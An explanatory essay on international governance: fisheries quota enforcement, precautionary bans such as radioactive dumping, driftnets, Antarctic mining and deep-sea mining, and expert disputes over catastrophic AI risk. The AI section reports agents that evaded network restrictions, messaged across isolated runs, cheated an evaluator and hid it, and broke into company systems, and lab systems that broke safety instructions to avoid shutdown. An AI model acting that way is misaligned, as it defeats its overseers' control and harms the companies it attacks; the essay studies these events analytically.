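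For 2027 ICES doubled its catch advice to 352,938 tonnes because the stock had risen back above the threshold. Either the earlier estimate was too low or unusually many young fish had joined the stock. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, adopted the advised total in November 2026, with Russia voting against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. Its members still had no agreement with all the coastal states on how to divide that total into national shares, the kind of conflict that Krasner described in global communications.

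### What made governments keep to the limits

Threats to trade have the clearest record. If a country undermined a conservation treaty, American law allowed the government to halve that country's fishing allocation in US waters or ban its fish products. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to the whaling moratorium, and in return the United States let it take 400 sperm whales without penalty. Japan ended openly commercial whaling by 1988, though it continued to kill whales for "research" and sell the meat. After the United States closed its waters to all foreign fleets, it could no longer threaten to reduce their allocations, and Norway announced that it would resume whaling. This sequence suggests that the threat had mattered, as trade threats did for bluefin tuna.

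Losing a market label has had less effect. North-east Atlantic mackerel lost its Marine Stewardship Council sustainability certificate in 2019, and catches continued to exceed the scientific advice. In 2026 the fisheries commission tried stronger measures against Russia. It limited Russian mackerel catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, and the EU, Britain and Iceland agreed to close their ports to vessels carrying more, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* (2026). The limit took effect in late August despite Russia's objection, so it is too early to judge the results.

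Better records make it harder to hide catches. Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, and most of this stopped after the IWC's members began exchanging observers in 1972. For bluefin tuna, ICCAT requires documents to accompany the fish from vessel to buyer, so researchers can check the trade against the quotas. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012) compares import with export records and converts the weight of fillets and loins back into whole fish. Since 2014, farms have also had to measure their fish with stereoscopic cameras. In 2006 the catch records were so poor that ICCAT's scientists did not run their usual stock model. They later ran it again, using their own estimates for 1998 to 2007 and reported catches for later years. Their use of reported catches shows more confidence in the records but does not prove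 that cheating ended.

Some bodies have agreed in advance on a *harvest rule*, a formula that converts each new stock estimate into a catch limit. Governments accept the formula before they know how much it will restrict their catch in a particular year. Some proposals for AI agreements borrow this idea. For blue whiting, which the mackerel countries also share, the rule caps yearly increases at 25 per cent. ICES advised exactly that increase for 2027 (Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*), and governments adopted the resulting total, again without agreeing on how to divide it.

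The evidence is stronger for southern bluefin tuna. In 2007 the scientists advising its commission, the CCSBT, asked for a harvest rule and an end to unreported catches. The commission adopted a rule in 2011, when the stock was at about 5 per cent of its unfished level, and by 2020 the stock had recovered to about 20 per cent. Members had also reduced their catches before the rule took effect, so the rule does not account for all of the recovery. The whaling procedure is also a harvest rule, but it has had no such effect because most members of the whaling commission did not want any commercial hunting.

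The four mackerel countries have asked ICES to test a rule that would reduce the fishing rate in proportion to any fall in the stock below a trigger level. For example, if the target rate were 0.2 a year and the trigger were 4 million tonnes of adult fish, a stock of 3 million tonnes would lower the rate to 0.2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 0.15. The countries also asked ICES to calculate what would happen without a rule if catches exceeded its advice by 10, 20 or 30 per cent every year.

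## Rules adopted before the science was settled

The whaling moratorium of 1982 was a precautionary rule, meaning that governments adopted it before scientists had established the harm. The Montreal Protocol was also partly precautionary, because governments signed it while the ozone science was still unsettled. Such rules are a test of whether states need expert agreement before they act. Some have lasted for decades, while others never became more than a declaration.

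### From "no excuse for delay" to proof of safety

Precautionary texts differ in what they require when the evidence is incomplete. The weakest form bars a government from giving uncertainty as its reason for waiting, though it may still wait for other reasons, such as cost. A stronger form requires it to act once it has good grounds for concern. The strongest form reverses the burden of proof, so that an activity stays forbidden until its proponents show that it is safe. Yandell Henderson wanted this rule for leaded petrol in 1925.

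The idea of precaution entered West German environmental law in the 1970s as *Vorsorge*, roughly "taking care in advance". In 1984 West Germany hosted the first conference of ministers on the North Sea, in Bremen. The ministers agreed that where knowledge was insufficient, states should strictly limit pollution at its source "for safety reasons". In London in November 1987, ministers from eight countries accepted that a precautionary approach might require them to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, published the text in *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987).

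The London ministers went further on some subjects than on others, as the table below shows. They also set a target of cutting the amount of persistent poisons reaching the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. At their next meeting, recorded in OSPAR's *Hague Declaration* (1990), they promised to keep applying the precautionary principle. These were political promises, but governments later wrote many of them into national law and binding conventions, according to OSPAR's *North Sea Conferences*.

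At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, nearly every government accepted a weaker version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage", calls only for "cost-effective" measures, and is to be applied by states "according to their capabilities". *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity*, from the Convention on Biological Diversity, prints Principle 15 beside the looser wording of the convention's preamble.

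| Text | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Damage could be serious or irreversible | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Biodiversity convention, preamble, 1992 | Biological diversity could shrink significantly | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures |
| North Sea declaration on toxic substances, 1987 | There is reason to think damage likely | States cut emissions at source without proof of the cause |
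| North Sea declaration on dumping, 1987 | Always | No dumping from 1989 unless land offers no practical alternative and somebody can show there is no risk |
| London Protocol on dumping, 1996 | Always | No dumping except of wastes on an approved list |

The approved list is called the "reverse list" because the older London Convention of 1972 listed what states could not dump (ACOPS's *London Convention and its Protocol on the Dumping of Waste at Sea*). Other treaties do not define the precautionary principle. The 1992 Treaty on European Union, reproduced in Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999), bases the Community's environmental policy on it, so courts and officials have had to decide how strong it is.

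### Radioactive waste at sea

Between 1946 and 1993, 13 countries dumped radioactive waste in the oceans (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994, *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes*). About two-thirds of the radioactivity came from reactors that the Soviet Union sank in the Arctic, most of them with damaged fuel. Nearly all the rest came from packaged low-level waste, mostly British, dumped in the north-east Atlantic. The London Convention prohibited the dumping of high-level waste but let states dump less radioactive waste with a special permit, and the amounts dumped in the Atlantic were still rising in the early 1980s.

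In 1983 the Pacific island states of Nauru and Kiribati, which feared Japanese plans to dump waste in their ocean, proposed a complete ban. The parties voted instead for a voluntary pause while scientists reviewed the practice. Britain voted against the pause and prepared another shipment, but transport unions refused to handle the waste. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which had also dumped waste in 1982, stopped too.

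In 1985 the scientists reported that they had found "no scientific or technical grounds" for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. The parties concluded that the report had shown neither that dumping was dangerous nor that it was harmless, and extended the pause. In *Resolution LDC.21(9)*, from IMO, the UN shipping agency that serves as the convention's secretariat, they asked for studies of whether anyone could prove that dumping would do no harm. They also noted that nobody had compared the risks at sea with those of keeping the waste on land.

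A second panel worked until 1993. In Sjoblom and Linsley's words, "entrenched positions" divided its technical group, and states on both sides quoted its ambiguous report. They say that none of the evidence put to the panel indicated a significant radiological effect from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. Both worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the ban reduced the agency's role under the convention, which may have influenced their judgment, but the 1985 panel had reached a similar view.

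In October 1993 Russia dumped liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan, and news of it inflamed the debate. The next month 37 countries voted for a ban, which gave members 100 days to opt out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*. Britain abstained because it had wanted the right to leave after 15 years (The Independent, 1993), but it soon accepted the ban. Its minister told Parliament that Britain had dumped nothing since 1983 and had already promised under another treaty not to do so before 2008 (Hansard, *Nuclear Waste Dumping at Sea*). Russia refused the ban until 2005, when it accepted after Japan had helped pay for a plant to treat Russia's liquid waste.

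Scientists had studied the dumping of low-level radioactive waste for ten years before the ban, and their findings mostly favoured the states that wanted to continue. The ban passed because most governments had come to want proof of safety, which no study could give them. Rémi Parmentier, who led much of Greenpeace's campaign, maintains that the restrictions on dumping would not exist without it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the British unions' refusal to handle the waste suggests that public pressure did more than the experts to keep it on land.

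### Driftnets and Antarctic minerals

In the 1980s several hundred boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the open Pacific for squid and tuna with driftnets, curtains of fine mesh up to 50 kilometres long. The nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and sharks, and American salmon fishers suspected that the nets were catching salmon too. Nobody knew how many animals died or whether their populations could withstand the losses.

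In December 1989 the UN General Assembly recommended a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas from mid-1992. States could avoid or lift it in any region where joint, statistically sound analysis supported effective conservation measures. In 1990, observers on part of the Japanese squid fleet counted roughly 1,700 dead whales and dolphins and 30,000 dead seabirds, but the count did not show what share of each population had died. In December 1991 the Assembly called for a complete moratorium by the end of 1992, because governments had reviewed the best data and could not rule out serious damage from the nets.

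General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but Japan gave way in November 1991 under the threat of American trade sanctions, and the other fleets followed. William Burke and two colleagues argued in a 1994 article that the evidence justified regulating the nets fishery by fishery, not banning them worldwide. Research since 1991 has given some support to each side. The ecologist Marc Mangel estimated in 1993 that the squid fishery had reduced one species, the northern right whale dolphin, to between 24 and 73 per cent of its former number, a range consistent with either a crisis or a moderate decline.

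In 1988, when nobody was mining in Antarctica or had found a deposit worth mining, the Antarctic Treaty states adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Several governments, including those of the United States and Britain, wanted to keep the option open in case somebody found oil. Early in 1989, an Argentine supply ship sank and leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Australia and France then announced that they would not ratify the convention, which could not take effect without Australia.

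The Antarctic Treaty states signed a protocol in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The prohibition has no end date, though it is often said to expire in 2048. Until then, the treaty's voting members can change it only unanimously. Afterwards, any of them may call a conference to review it, but the ban stays until a binding system for regulating mining is in force. Geologists have continued to work in Antarctica. Russian ships have collected seismic data there on rocks that may hold oil, which Moscow calls science and its critics call prospecting.

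### Modified organisms and Arctic fish

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in January 2000, gives countries the right to refuse imports of living organisms altered by genetic engineering, mostly seeds, but does not itself ban them. Scientists did not yet know whether such plants would spread, cross with wild relatives or harm other species, or whether the answer would be the same in Mexico, where maize originated, as in Iowa. Farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina were already growing them on a large scale. Resistance from those three governments and three allies had caused the talks to collapse a year before the protocol was adopted.

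Article 10 of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety lets a country decide as it thinks appropriate on importing a living modified organism, even when the extent of the potential harm is scientifically uncertain. The importing country may also require the exporter to carry out and pay for the risk assessment. An exporting country can ask for a review when new evidence appears, and the importing country must answer within 90 days. More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, but the United States, Canada and Argentina have not. It could work without them because each importing country applies it at its own border.

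Much research followed, though most of it did not come from the protocol. The European Commission reviewed 130 projects it had funded and concluded in 2010 that biotechnology was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Countries that had restricted genetically modified crops mostly kept their restrictions.

The Central Arctic agreement is the clearest of the five cases. Ice had always covered the high seas around the North Pole, but by the 2010s as much as 40 per cent of the area was open water in some summers. Nobody fished there or knew whether there were fish to catch. In 2012 more than 2,000 scientists asked governments to delay fishing until research showed what its effects would be. Nine states and the European Union signed the agreement in Greenland on 3 October 2018. The signatories included China, Japan and South Korea, which have long-distance fishing fleets. The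 agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres.

The parties to the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement agreed to keep their vessels from fishing commercially in its high seas until rules based on science exist, and to set up a joint research programme. The agreement took effect in June 2021 and runs for 16 years, then renews itself every five years unless a party objects. In 2022, scientists who had drifted with the ice aboard a ship reported that they had found a few Atlantic cod, but far too few fish of any kind for a commercial fishery.

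### Geoengineering and deep-sea mining

In October 2010 the members of the biodiversity convention, meeting in Nagoya, tried the same approach on *geoengineering*, large-scale intervention to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. They invited governments to prevent any such activity that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted small studies in a controlled setting. The decision is not binding, and the United States is not a member of the convention. In 2012 an American businessman spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada to feed plankton. Two years ago private companies were already selling "cooling credits" for balloons of sulphur dioxide.

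The members of the London Protocol have made the most progress towards binding rules, though only for the sea. For now, they allow ocean fertilisation only for research (IMO). In 2013 they adopted an amendment that would make this limit binding, but too few members have accepted it for it to take effect. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025), from the carbon capture research programme IEAGHG, describes rapid growth in private interest and says the subject took up more of the meeting than any other. A working group must propose a way forward in 2026 on newer methods, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater and sinking plant matter (IMO).

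Elsewhere, talks on geoengineering have stalled. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly for an expert review in 2019 but withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. It tried again in 2024 and failed because several African and Pacific states wanted an agreement not to use solar geoengineering and feared that even an expert group would make the technology respectable.

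States that want to pause deep-sea mining have to overcome existing law. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts the potato-sized lumps of metal on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico under the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, which has to organise their mining as well as protect the seabed. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the authority two years to finish its mining rules, after which it would have to consider applications even without them. The authority missed the deadline, and its July 2025 session also ended without rules. By then nearly 40 states supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

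In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Within days of the order, The Metals Company, whose subsidiary Nauru sponsors, applied to the American authorities. In January 2026 those authorities merged exploration licences and mining permits into one procedure. China and many supporters of a pause on seabed mining call the American approach a breach of international law.

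Meanwhile the evidence has improved. Biologists who returned in 2023 to the track of a 1979 mining test found that some small animals had come back but that the sediment was still scarred. A 2025 study funded by The Metals Company reported that the company's own trial had cut the number of small animals in the machine's tracks by 37 per cent and the number of species by 32 per cent. Researchers still cannot say how far the plumes of mud would spread if a company mined for decades.

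### When governments agree early

Cases where precautionary rules have held tend to share four features: few or no people were already engaged in the activity, little was lost by giving it up, the activity was narrow and easy to see, and the rule came with a date or procedure for review.

| Activity | Who was already doing it | How easy it is to see | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping radioactive waste | Four European states and, secretly, the Soviet Union | Easy near ports, hard in the Arctic | Every 25 years |
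| Large driftnets | Several hundred boats from three places | Easy from the air | 1989 resolution only |
| Antarctic mining | Nobody | Easy | On request from 2048 |
| Trade in modified organisms | Large exporters | Needs a laboratory test | Case by case |
| Central Arctic fishing | Nobody | Easy by satellite | 2037, then every five years |
| Geoengineering | Almost nobody in 2010 | Depends on the method | No date |
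| Deep-sea mining | Nobody commercially | Easy | No pause agreed |

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much how many people already depend on the activity. Suppose that a ten-year study will establish whether it is safe. If it is dangerous, starting now would leave everyone 500 worse off in the end, after counting its earnings. If it is safe, a pause loses ten years of earnings and nothing else. A pause is then worth its cost when

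p × 500 > (1 − p) × ten years' earnings

where p is the chance that the activity is dangerous. If it earns nothing yet, any chance at all justifies the pause. If it earns 1 a year, the chance has to exceed about 2 per cent, and if it earns 20 a year, about 29 per cent. Governments could agree on the Central Arctic while disagreeing widely about p, because the answer was the same for all of them. With a large industry at stake, they would have had to settle the science first.

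None of the four conditions is strictly necessary. The driftnet fleets were large, but they belonged to three exporters that the United States could threaten. Modified crops met almost none of the conditions, but the protocol survived by leaving each decision to the importer. The four conditions together are not sufficient either. Deep-sea mining meets most of them, since no commercial mine exists and a mining ship is hard to hide, but the states that want a pause have not secured one.

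The legal starting point probably explains part of the difference. In Antarctica, nobody could mine under the 1988 convention until Australia ratified it, so opponents only had to refuse ratification. The seabed authority's rules already provide for mining, so supporters of a pause have to win over governments that want mining to go ahead. Expected profits also matter. Contractors have spent money on exploration, and the American government wants metals that do not come through China.

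Geoengineering mainly fails the conditions that the activity be narrow and visible. The 2010 decision covered almost every deliberate way of reflecting sunlight or storing carbon on a large scale, from mirrors in space to iron in the sea, so a government could support it without knowing what it had promised to forbid. Proposals to prohibit particular uses of AI depend on the same kind of definition. There are just seven cases, and most are well known because they succeeded, so the conditions are only a reasonable guess.

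### Objections to precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against the strong form of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that it forbids every option, including the precaution itself, because every option carries some risk. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, the waste that Britain did not dump at sea had to go somewhere on land, where it could also leak. Solar geoengineering is a harder case because the untested technology might be dangerous, and the warming it is meant to reduce is dangerous too.

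If, in the calculation above, people used a substitute during the pause that did harm worth 5 a year, the pause would add 50 in harm whatever the study found. For an activity that earns 1 a year, the chance of danger needed to justify the pause would then rise from 2 to about 12 per cent.

Defenders answer that few governments have adopted the principle Sunstein attacks. The Rio wording requires measures to be cost-effective, which already means comparing the risks of acting with those of waiting. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that precaution is reasonable only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they would give up. The Central Arctic fits these conditions well, but geoengineering does not because the alternative may also be unacceptable, so the principle gives little guidance there.

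Others object that people lose benefits while they wait. Scientists had engineered Golden Rice to supply vitamin A in the laboratory by 2000, but the Philippines did not approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court there revoked the approval in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India. Precaution did not cause all of that loss, since the early varieties also yielded poorly. Ending a delay does not help a child who went blind in the meantime, so it matters whether the people harmed by a pause are the ones it protects.

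Rules can also stay in force after the original reasons for them no longer hold. The whaling commission promised to review its moratorium by 1990 and has never lifted it. IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993), which bans radioactive dumping, requires the parties to complete a scientific study every 25 years but also lets them consider any other factors they think appropriate. They have finished the first study and confirmed the ban (IMO). Supporters can fairly say that voters do not want the waste in the sea at any dose, but the scientific review does not test a ban justified by values in this way.

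How easily a rule can be ended depends largely on who has to act. States that want to dump low-level radioactive waste again would need a two-thirds majority to change the ban. A single member can block the automatic renewal of the Central Arctic fisheries agreement in 2037, so members that want to keep it have a reason to produce research that convinces the others.

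## What experts agree and dispute about catastrophic risk from AI

Precaution is easiest when an activity has hardly begun. Advanced AI is already a large industry, so a government considering a pause would want to know how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers often give a single probability, nicknamed "p(doom)", that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. But two researchers who both say 10 per cent may disagree about what would cause the catastrophe and how to prevent it. One may fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, and want governments to restrict access to AI. The other may fear that nobody can control AI systems, and want companies to stop building them. Their views are easier to compare when extent, causes, consequences and remedy are considered separately.

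### Two assessment panels and one chairman

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, leads both of the main international assessments. More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and its reviewers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The report concluded that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, although the relevant abilities were improving, and that experts differed widely on how likely such a loss was.

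The UN General Assembly set up the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members have to document consensus and disagreement among scientists without prescribing policy, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026). Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the panel's findings do not need governments' approval. Governments therefore cannot remove statements they dislike, but they also have not accepted any of the findings.

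Bengio's co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Bengio leads both assessments and is one of the best-known advocates of caution, so agreement between the assessments is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected bodies would be.

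### Extent: what AI systems can do and have done

Experts largely agree that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. In its July report, the UN panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks they can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If complexity means the time a person would need, a system that can now complete one-hour tasks could, in two years, complete tasks of about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one.

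The panel also found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, will follow instructions. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the panel's finding that some systems in laboratories violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

That summer, evidence also began to come from outside laboratories. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's page on its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing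 Human Control*. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and how to beat it.

Nobody seriously disputes these events, but experts disagree about what they imply for more capable systems. The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it says that it does not predict one, but that this uncertainty is no evidence that the systems will stay controllable. People stopped the agents, which counts against the most alarming interpretations, but the agents were weaker than those that companies expect to build.

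### Causes: misaligned goals or careless companies

In the brief, the panel distinguishes ordinary errors from *misalignment*, in which a capable system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Better skills reduce ordinary errors but can make misalignment worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages in which the panel counts the incident as a case of misalignment. Bengio lists three conditions for a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system.

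Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this diagnosis. They argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so it was logical for them to take harmful shortcuts. They also object to reading the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the context. They think an ordinary failure of security and oversight has been mistaken for a new kind of danger.

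The two explanations overlap. The panel itself calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and Tucker and colleagues do not deny that the agents cheated. If careless testing was the whole cause, such incidents should stop once companies isolate their tests properly, but if training also gives agents unwanted goals, more capable agents should keep finding ways around sound precautions. A single incident in which security was poor cannot show which explanation is right.

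### Consequences: what the surveys measured

Experts disagree most about whether a loss of control could end in extinction. In the brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the panel notes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others consider it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face incident. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake.

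In the 2024 round, respondents to the main question estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, but answers varied widely. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

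The 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows how much the wording matters. A public event at Harvard University, where researchers put an adapted version of the same question to the audience, shows the effect of who answers:

| Who answered | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 per cent | 16.2 per cent |
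| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5 per cent | 14.4 per cent |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10 per cent | 19.4 per cent |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same as the first question | 10 per cent | 18.3 per cent |
| Harvard audience | Like the first, with the word "unimpeded" added | about 50 per cent | 50.5 per cent |

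The researchers who were asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher median estimate than those asked about extinction through AI from any cause, even though the second category includes the first. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024 may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

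The Harvard figures, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), are about what one would expect from people who choose to attend an event on the subject, though the changed wording and later date may also have raised them. Self-selection could affect the AI Impacts survey too. About 760 respondents, or 4 per cent of the people invited, gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Grace's team tried to limit the problem in 2023 by paying respondents and giving few hints of the survey's content beforehand. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ*, written before the latest results came out, that critics underrate its methods. The survey could also be biased in the other direction, because staff of the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably under-represented.

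Asking directly about extinction also makes it seem more prominent than it is in researchers' minds. Portfolio reports that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent said AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns for the next five years from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and no more than 27 per cent chose any one risk.

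The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a different group of people from AI Impacts and asks them a different question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and says the institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and forecasters with strong records. The institute invites experts to join, so its results, like those of AI Impacts, do not come from a random sample. In spring 2026 its researchers also asked about a disaster in which AI kills at least 10 per cent of the world's people, according to *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. That is about 800 million deaths, far short of extinction, whereas permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. The results of the two surveys therefore cannot be averaged.

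In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent. Knowledge of AI and forecasting skill may both matter, but nobody knows how much weight to give each.

The institute also misdescribed one of its own results, at first reporting a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest description of events. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent would choose it, the average answer would be 23 per cent even though nobody expected the panel as a whole to prefer it. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, records that it corrected the description after criticism.

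### Remedy: research, liability or a slower pace

Among remedies, experts agree most widely on the need for more research. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more work on AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers methods for monitoring and controlling AI systems and for responding to incidents. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. This agreement covers what to study and what counts as good practice, but it falls short of a consensus on remedies. The UN panel holds that neither alignment nor technical controls work perfectly, so it favours several layers of protection.

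AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them what speed of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34 per cent, the current pace by 29 per cent and a slower pace by 34 per cent. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have moved after the events of the summer, but measuring the change would require asking a similar sample the same question again.

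Tucker and colleagues want governments to hold companies liable for the damage they cause. Governments could do this without first settling the dispute over extinction. The panel accepts that liability has a role but sees difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one company to pay. Liability suits the harms that experts agree on better than the ones they dispute, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

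Whether governments should wait for more science is in dispute, and news reports have blurred the panel's position on it. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reported that the panel's September brief urged them not to wait. But according to the panel's own page, the brief makes no recommendations and reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. The message "Do not wait" came from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, when the July report came out, according to UN News (2026). The panel came closest to that message in July, when it described the dilemma that governments need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is an argument against waiting for certainty, but it does not specify which measures to take in the meantime.

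### The strongest arguments on each side

Bengio argues that developers cannot show that their systems will remain safe as they become more capable, and that a mistake could be irreversible. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and later won a Nobel Prize, argues that the situation is unprecedented because people have never built anything that might soon be smarter than they are. He called a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

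Other researchers stress the speed of AI progress. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers whose tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If AI systems then improved their successors, people would have less time to notice and correct a fault. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

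Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, thinks that the large language models behind today's agents will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will design safe systems step by step, as they did with jet engines. His first argument is about when and how human-level AI will arrive, so it is less reassuring about systems below that level, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

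The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that current methods lead to general intelligence. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached it. Yet he supports rules on AI because he worries about careless use of unreliable systems. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and has long argued for regulation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, firms and courts adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that people can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, without first solving alignment. They consider estimates of the probability of extinction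 too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on. They favour making society more resilient, and warn that strict limits on who may build AI would concentrate power.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. Familiar security methods would probably have prevented much of it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But slow adoption offered no protection, because a developer was still testing the agents when it happened.

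### Disputes over facts, timing and remedies

| Dispute | Kind | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Did training give the agents unwanted goals, or did they exploit a badly run test? | Fact | Well-secured tests by several developers |
| Are more capable agents harder to control? | Fact | The same tests on successive models |
| When will AI be able to do research without people? | Timing | Independent records of how much research developers hand over to AI |
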